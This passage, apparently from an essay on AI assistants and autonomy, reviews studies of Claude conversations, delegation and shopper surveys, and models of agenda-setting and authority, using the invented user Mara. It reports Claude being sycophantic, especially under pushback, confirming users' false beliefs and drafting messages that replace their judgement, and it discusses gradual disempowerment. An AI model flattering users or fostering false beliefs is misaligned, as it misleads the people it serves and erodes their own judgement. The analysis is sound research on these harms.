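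The definition makes the problem worse, because a change in someone's values counted as actualised only if the person later regretted or disowned it. The instructions treated a change that the user had thought over and felt to be authentic as "genuine moral learning", so the classifier would not flag the case of Beth, Mele's brainwashed philosopher. The more completely a chatbot changed someone's values, the less regret the classifier would detect. Christman's test is at least based on how people would react if they learned where a value came from, but a transcript rarely contains that reaction.

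False beliefs don't raise this difficulty, because the classifier didn't require regret for them. It found them in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and most of the people concerned went on believing what Claude had confirmed. Someone can check whether the police are watching a user's house, but there is no comparable way to check whether she ought to value her career above her friends.

Regret can also mislead in the other direction, because it can depend on how a message was received. One example in the instructions is a user who sent a drafted message and damaged a relationship. If the message had won her partner back, she would probably have thanked Claude, though the words would have been no more her own. Regret that comes before any reply is better evidence, and so is a complaint about the message itself, such as that sending it felt "like playing someone else's game".

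The classifier also counted people who kept consulting Claude although they wished they didn't. They resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who acts on a desire he wishes he didn't have. In their case, regret is direct evidence of that conflict, whether or not the advice turned out well.

### Why people approve

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had rated a reply with a thumbs up or down. About 80 per cent had a thumbs up. The rate was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, on all three measures. It was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, which is unsurprising because the classifier identified these cases partly by the users' regret. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs up more often than average.

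People may enjoy being told what to do, flattery may please them in the moment, or some of these conversations may simply have been helpful. In one invented example, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten, can't think straight and asks the AI to decide for her. One reply orders her to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. Another gives similar advice but adds that she knows her own situation best. The researchers count the first reply as disempowering, which seems harsh. She asked for a decision about one afternoon, and Dworkin could fairly call her request an exercise of autonomy.

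A preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, scored the first reply far higher than the second (0.838 against −0.139). Companies use such models to train chatbots, so it would be a serious problem if the models generally scored disempowering replies higher. Across 360 invented conversations, however, picking the replies that this model scored highest barely changed how often they were disempowering. Training of this kind may therefore do little to either encourage or remove the behaviour.

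In conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, rising faster from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. Personal topics became more popular, which explains only part of the rise at most, because the rate also rose within those topics. Anthropic had released new models in May, yet the rise was gradual. The data can't distinguish between these and other possible explanations. Users may have become more willing to confide, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings. People may also have had fewer technical failures to complain about as Claude improved, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

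### Later and outside evidence

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In roughly 6 per cent, the user asked what to do in their own life. Of these, 26 per cent concerned careers and 12 per cent relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations and in 25 per cent of those about relationships.

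Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back, at 18 per cent compared with 9 per cent. Sharma and colleagues had treated pushback as a sign that people were still using their own judgement. It may be, but someone who argues until the chatbot gives in could also wrongly believe that her view has survived a challenge. That would undermine the answerability that Westlund values.

In a test built from conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. The December rates may therefore overstate the problem in newer models. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

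Independent researchers at Stanford found more reassuring evidence about how much people hand over to AI. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, using data that Anthropic supplied. The person led and the AI assisted in 72 per cent of them. People used Claude's output unchanged in 13 per cent of the most consequential conversations, compared with 21 per cent of the least consequential. They most often reworked it substantially.

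This is compatible with the findings about scripted messages. Shao and colleagues studied work and personal tasks together, and their scale of consequences gave weight to financial, legal and public effects. Personal health and lifestyle ranked near the bottom of their nine areas, so people could be careful with contracts and still send a break-up message as the chatbot drafted it. Neither study had data on what users did after they closed the chat. The Stanford team also refined its classifier until it matched the team's own labels on ten sample conversations per measure, which is a small sample for checking a classifier used on a quarter of a million conversations.

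The available records of ChatGPT conversations mostly show their topics. OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming studied 1.5 million conversations in 2025. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that 28.3 per cent sought practical guidance and 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that help with writing mostly meant editing. If Claude's users are similar, only a small minority have it write their love letters from scratch. But the ChatGPT figures don't show how often guidance on any topic replaced the user's own judgement.

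Studies that ask people directly can add what transcripts leave out. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who depended on chatbots described using them for choices ranging from restaurants to work and health. Some felt this helped them decide well, but people who had watched others do it saw relying on a chatbot for big decisions as a sign of struggle. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study with a corresponding author at Google, recommends comparing how capable people feel with what they can do, immediately and over time. For Mara, that would mean asking whether she feels more in control of her job search, then having her plan one without the assistant.

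## The person who only approves

Mara could probably still plan a job search by herself, but she rarely needs to. Every Monday her AI assistant sends her five openings, and she ticks the ones she likes. No application goes out without her consent. A common worry about AI is that people in her position keep final approval but lose everything that made it valuable.

### What an approver can lose

Mara used to look for job openings herself and now picks from five that an AI recommender gives her. She can still compare them by her own criteria, such as a short commute and a small firm.

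Next, she could lose her criteria. If the assistant adds a table that rates each opening on pay, promotion prospects and "culture fit", she might start comparing jobs by those columns because they are in front of her. After that, she could lose the standard by which she approves, her idea of what makes a job good. If she once thought a good job left her evenings free, and now thinks a good job is one that scores well in the table, she no longer checks the assistant's work against anything outside it when she approves.

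She reads a list and ticks some boxes at every stage, so her approvals don't reveal how much she has lost. Frankfurt's test doesn't help either, because approving something is a way of endorsing it.

People often choose from somebody else's options, as they do in restaurants. They also borrow criteria from friends and magazines, often to their benefit. Losing her own standard would be much worse for Mara, because she would then have no basis for noticing that the options or criteria were poor. These losses can also happen in a different order. A music feed, for example, can shift a listener's taste without ever showing her a criterion.

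### Where the worry comes from

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagined a future in which people can copy their minds into computers and connect parts of one mind to parts of another. Competition leads these uploaded minds to buy abilities they used to have themselves. They rent one module for arithmetic and another to put their thoughts into words. Eventually some ask why they should make decisions about their personal lives when "certified executive-modules" can scan their goals and manage their assets accordingly. Those who prefer to do things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.

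Bostrom raised this possibility to undermine the confident view that evolution will keep producing things we value, not to predict that it would happen. The disaster he feared, a rich and technically advanced society in which nobody is conscious, also differs from Mara's. His executive module serves goals a person already has, whereas Mara's assistant may have helped to form hers.

His argument depends on competition, which affects some of Mara's choices more than others. She can pick her own music without falling behind anyone. But if other applicants let agents send two hundred applications a week, sending four careful ones could put her at a disadvantage.

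Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar worry to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work and thought. As AI replaces that work and thought, people could lose both kinds of influence, even if no AI system tries to seize power. In the government they describe, politicians still pass the laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, and any human review of an AI system's decisions may depend on more AI.

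Shopping matters to this argument because consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and companies learn what people want from what they buy. If agents do the choosing, coat makers have a reason to do whatever gets agents to select their coats. Allouah and colleagues' experiment with product descriptions rewritten for shopping agents is a small example. Eventually this could change which coats exist, and even people who shopped without an agent would be choosing from a range designed for software.

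Kulveit and colleagues make an argument but don't measure how far any of this has gone. Their claim is also about influence, and people could lose control of an economy without any change in what they want. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The worry about Mara could come true with the assistant she has now, without that assumption, because it depends mostly on what she stops doing for herself.

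### Why a worse fallback brings worse proposals

Economists studied people who can only approve or refuse long before shopping agents existed. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled places where officials propose a budget, such as one for schools, and voters accept or reject it. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. In Oregon, the fallback depended on what a school district had spent in 1916, plus 6 per cent a year. The officials want the largest budget that will pass, and voters can't hold out for a better one because only the officials can propose one.

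The same reasoning applies to one person and an assistant. Let 0 stand for exactly the coat Mara wants, and let larger numbers stand for coats further from it. Her fallback, q, is the coat she would end up with if she refused. She accepts a proposal x when

|x| ≤ |q|

Suppose she is so out of practice that the coat she would find by shopping alone is 10 units from her ideal. She would then accept a proposal 8 units away. If she could still find a coat 2 units away by herself, she would refuse that proposal, and the assistant would have to offer one closer than 2. In either case, a provider that earned more from coats further from her ideal would propose one only slightly closer to it than the coat she would find herself.

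Mara would rightly approve every proposal, since each is at least as good as her alternative. The provider could truthfully report a 100 per cent approval rate whether the coats were at 2 or at 8.

Losing the ability to choose unaided therefore leaves her worse off even if she never uses it. As she forgets which shops are good and how a coat should fit, her fallback might slip from 2 to 5 and then to 10, and the proposals could get worse at the same pace. What Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment would speed this up, because people have less reason to build a skill once they expect a machine to take it over.

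Romer and Rosenthal concluded that taking away part of people's right to approve can leave them better off, because it improves what happens when they say no. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose voters want to spend $10 million on schools and dislike overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If refusing means the schools get nothing, voters will accept anything up to $20 million. If the law lets officials spend $6 million without a vote, the same voters will refuse anything above $14 million. Mara could improve her own fallback by telling the assistant to reorder last year's coat whenever she turns down its proposal.

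Rival proposals would help her more. Suppose two agents each earn money only if she picks their coat. If one proposes 8, the other can win with 7, the first can then win with 6, and so on towards 0. Mara gets nearly what she wants, even though her own shopping would still end at 10. Counter-proposals also restore control, because if she can answer "that one, but without the hood" and the assistant has to look for it, she is making some of the options herself.

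Rival agents help only if they really compete. Two agents that run on the same language model may share its biases, and two that take money from the same sellers have little reason to outdo each other. Mara also has to recognise which proposal is closer to what she wants, and the participants in Schleef's lottery experiment were poor at judging what a better algorithm was worth to them. Romer and Rosenthal's model avoids this difficulty by assuming that voters know exactly what they want.

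The model also keeps her ideal fixed at 0. If the assistant had gradually moved her ideal to 8, a coat at 8 would seem perfect to her, and no rival could win her back by offering one at 0. The agenda-setter model explains what she loses when the assistant picks the options. Only models with changing standards, like Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, explain how she could also lose the standard she judges them by.

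### The right to decide and control of the decision

Mara could have good alternatives and still approve whatever the assistant suggests, because she doesn't know enough to overrule it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have limited control over their company's board. The board may defer to the top executives, who often rubber-stamp projects from their divisions.

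In their model, a principal and an agent both try to find out how good several projects are. With probability E, the principal learns enough to pick the project that suits her best, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she relies on the agent, who is informed with probability e and proposes his own favourite. On average, his favourite gives her a share α of what hers would have given. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

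E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose B is 10, e is 0.9 and α is 0.6. If Mara looks properly into half of the decisions, she can expect 5 + 2.7 = 7.7 from each. If she looks into only a tenth, she can expect 1 + 4.86 = 5.86, and the assistant has real authority over 81 per cent of the decisions, although she has the formal right to make every one.

Approving proposals without checking them can still be sensible, because checking takes time and overruling a proposal she knows nothing about could leave her with something worse. If α were 0.95, checking a tenth of the decisions instead of half would lower her result only from about 9.3 to 8.7. Her result therefore depends heavily on how well the assistant's favourites match hers, but checking less makes her less able to judge that match.

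Aghion and Tirole expect subordinates to gain real authority when their superior has too many decisions to make or too little time for each. An assistant that asks for approval a dozen times a day creates both conditions. Aghion and Tirole also mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they do nothing before it arrives. Mara would keep more control over her job search if she wrote down what she wanted before opening the shortlist.

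They also find that a boss can gain by giving up the right to overrule an employee, because the employee then has more reason to look for good projects. Software searches just as thoroughly after a hundred refusals, so Mara has less reason than most managers to avoid overruling it.

### What people give up to keep a decision

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found that the large majority of participants valued making a decision themselves beyond any benefit to their results. They developed an experimental method that compares what people could expect from keeping control with what they would demand before giving it up. For example, suppose a person's prospects are worth $10 to her if she decides, and she will hand over the decision only if that raises their value to at least $12. If she cared only about results, she would accept anything above $10,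 so the extra $2 is the value she places on deciding.

Ferreira's *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* reports follow-up experiments in France and Japan that compared independence from others, power, and self-reliance as possible motives. In both countries, self-reliance was the only significant motive.

If that is right, approving an assistant's proposals may give people little of what they value in deciding, since they are no longer relying on themselves. But a person may feel that she has decided once she has pressed the button to approve, in which case her wish for control would not protect her.

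### Consulting, drafting and acting

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied how much people would let an AI do. They measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option but appealed to a competing value. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option.

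Participants then considered new tasks, such as apologising, giving to charity and screening job applicants, and could pick one of the advisers or none. They picked none in 12 per cent of choices when the AI would only advise, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The figures for advising and acting cover the same six tasks, so the gap is fairly good evidence that people resist handing over the last step. The drafting figure comes from other tasks, so it is harder to compare.

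People with stronger priorities refused an adviser more often. The third of participants who most clearly ranked one value above its competitor chose no adviser in 41 per cent of drafting choices, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the weakest priorities. This suggests that people with a firm standard of their own keep more of a choice to themselves. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the link was not significant when the AI would act rather than draft.

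When participants chose which adviser to ask about a dilemma, they picked the one that argued for the opposite option 40 per cent of the time, and the one that agreed with them completely 31 per cent of the time. This would be good news if participants were seeking out arguments against their own views, because that is more than approving. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the "opposite" option all along.

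Participants gave the AI permission to act in 62 per cent of choices, but the tasks were hypothetical. It is easier to let software apologise to an imaginary friend than to a real one.

### What shoppers report

Surveys of shoppers find more reluctance, though most of the sponsors sell services to businesses. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 322 US consumers and found that no more than 11 per cent would let AI make the decision, even for cheap things such as household supplies. Omnisend, which sells marketing software to online shops, found that 8.29 per cent of its US respondents were fully comfortable with AI completing a purchase, according to Practical Ecommerce. SalesTechStar's *Two-Thirds of Shoppers Say ‘No’ to AI Shopping Assistants* reports Omnisend's finding that 66 per cent would refuse to let AI buy for them even if it got them a better deal. Bartling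 and colleagues' participants also gave up gains to keep control, but the survey respondents lost no money by refusing a hypothetical deal.

People are more relaxed about advice. eMarketer's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see* cites an Envision Horizons survey in which 36.7 per cent were comfortable buying household items mainly on an AI's recommendation, and 5.8 per cent were comfortable buying baby products that way. The figure for household items is more than three times Gartner's. One likely reason is that Gartner asked about letting AI decide, while a shopper who follows a recommendation still makes the purchase herself. Many people seem content to give up most of a choice as long as they approve the purchase themselves.

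Other surveys come closer to counting refusals. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research on how many suggested products people reject. *Shoppers embrace AI assistants but ditch poor advice* (Tarre, 2026) covers a survey of 2,000 British and American consumers, commissioned by Nosto, which sells personalisation software to shops. Forsta, which sells customer-research software, surveyed 1,000 Americans for its *2026 retail consumer study*. The table gives these results and one from Omnisend.

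| Source | What people did with AI's proposals |
|---|---|
| Broderick | Rejected about six in ten suggested products |
| Tarre, on Nosto's survey | 69 per cent of those who got irrelevant suggestions stopped using the assistant and searched elsewhere |
| Practical Ecommerce, on Omnisend's survey | 56.4 per cent always or usually double-checked recommendations before buying |
| Forsta | 58 per cent had bought something on an AI's recommendation |

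People clearly still alter or refuse much of what AI proposes, as they did in Choi and colleagues' pension experiment and the Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues studied. But some of the survey figures are less reassuring than they look. A shopper who sees five coats and buys one has rejected 80 per cent of them, so a rejection rate of 60 per cent is possible even if an AI found every product she considered. Nosto's figure covers only people who had noticed that the suggestions were bad. Someone who double-checks a recommendation may do so by reading reviews that the assistant picked out.

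Surveys about regret are also hard to interpret. Walk-Morris's *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (2026) reports a survey by SmartCustomer, a consumer-review company, in which some shoppers regretted following AI's advice. Sandle's *More than half of adults have blamed an algorithm* (2026) reports that most adults in another survey had blamed an algorithm for a decision they regretted. Someone could be in that majority because of one bad film, and people also regret many choices they make alone. By contrast, E-Commerce Times' *Despite Satisfying Advice, Consumer AI Distrust Persists* describes a survey of 1,000 consumers for the software company Akeneo, in which 84 per cent of those who had bought something on an AI's recommendation reported a positive experience.

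Regret is partly reassuring, because a person needs some standard of her own to regret a choice. Satisfaction is weaker evidence that she has one, because her standards can shift to fit the products she receives, though buying a few bottles of shampoo is unlikely to change them.

A more direct test would be to see what people do with a bad proposal. With Mara's agreement, her provider could include one plainly unsuitable coat a month in its proposals and count how often she approved it. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. If she consistently rejected the planted coats, she would have real authority over her wardrobe, even if she rarely refused any others.

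### Kings, patients and matchmakers

A defender of assistants can point out that people have always chosen from other people's proposals. Kings decided on their ministers' proposals, patients consent to treatments that doctors suggest, and families in many countries have used matchmakers. If choosing this way means that Mara does not govern her own life, the same is true of almost everyone who has ever lived.

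The comparison is fair where approvers had other sources of advice. A king whose ministers disagreed heard rival proposals. A patient can get a second opinion, and in many countries the doctor must explain the reasonable alternatives, which makes it harder to present one treatment as the only choice. A family could go to another matchmaker if the first kept suggesting unsuitable matches.

Other precedents count against assistants. A king who heard everything from one minister could end up ruling in name only. The matchmaker often worked for the parents, and the bride had at most a veto. Nadia, whose parents expect to choose her husband, might be free to refuse their candidate, but if refusing means losing her family (a fallback of 10 in the agenda-setter model), she may accept a man far from what she wants.

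Patients also differ from Mara in where they get their standards. A patient sees her doctor a few times a year and learns elsewhere what she wants from life, so she can judge the doctor's proposals by standards the doctor did little to shape. Mara's assistant picks her music and clothes as well as her job openings, and she talks to it every day. A closer parallel to the assistant is Cardinal Fleury, who tutored the young Louis XV and later governed France as his chief minister.

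### What a veto can do

Another reply is that the right to refuse is real power. The agenda-setter model supports this, because the assistant has to offer coats Mara likes at least as much as her fallback, even if she never refuses one. With a fallback of 2, she would approve every coat and still control her wardrobe fairly closely. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that she has lost control, just as it didn't prove that the coats were good.

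But a veto can only block things. A US president who wants to spend less than Congress does can threaten to veto its spending bill. If he wants to spend more, a veto adds no money, and spending may end up even lower without the bill. Mara can likewise refuse large companies every Monday without ever seeing the small firm that the assistant filtered out.

Her one advantage over the president is that her refusals can change later proposals. If the assistant learns from them, turning down ten large companies may eventually lead it to suggest a small one. Giving a reason would help, since the assistant might otherwise conclude that she dislikes the industry. But the assistant also learns from the approvals she gives without thinking.

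### Saving attention for large choices

Dworkin held that a person can hand over choices autonomously, and one good reason to do so is to have more time for the choices that matter. Suppose Mara has two hours a week for forty decisions, or three minutes each. If she hands over 35 small ones completely, she has 24 minutes for each of the remaining five. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she gives up real authority over small choices, such as which shampoo to buy, and gains it over important ones, such as those about her job. The gap between household items and baby products in Envision Horizons' survey suggests that many people would already divide their choices roughly this way.

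This is a good argument for delegation but a poor one for approving everything. Forty requests for approval would leave Mara three minutes for each, and she would probably rubber-stamp most of them. She would have more control if the assistant bought shampoo without asking, within a spending limit, and, when she was looking for work, did nothing except search.

The argument fails if Mara spends the time she saves on more videos. It also fails for small choices that add up to something large, as her thousands of songs do, and for small choices that teach her something. Reading forty job advertisements is tedious, but it is partly how people find out which kinds of work they would hate. If the assistant reads them for her, she comes to the large choice with 24 minutes to spend on it but less idea of what she is looking for.
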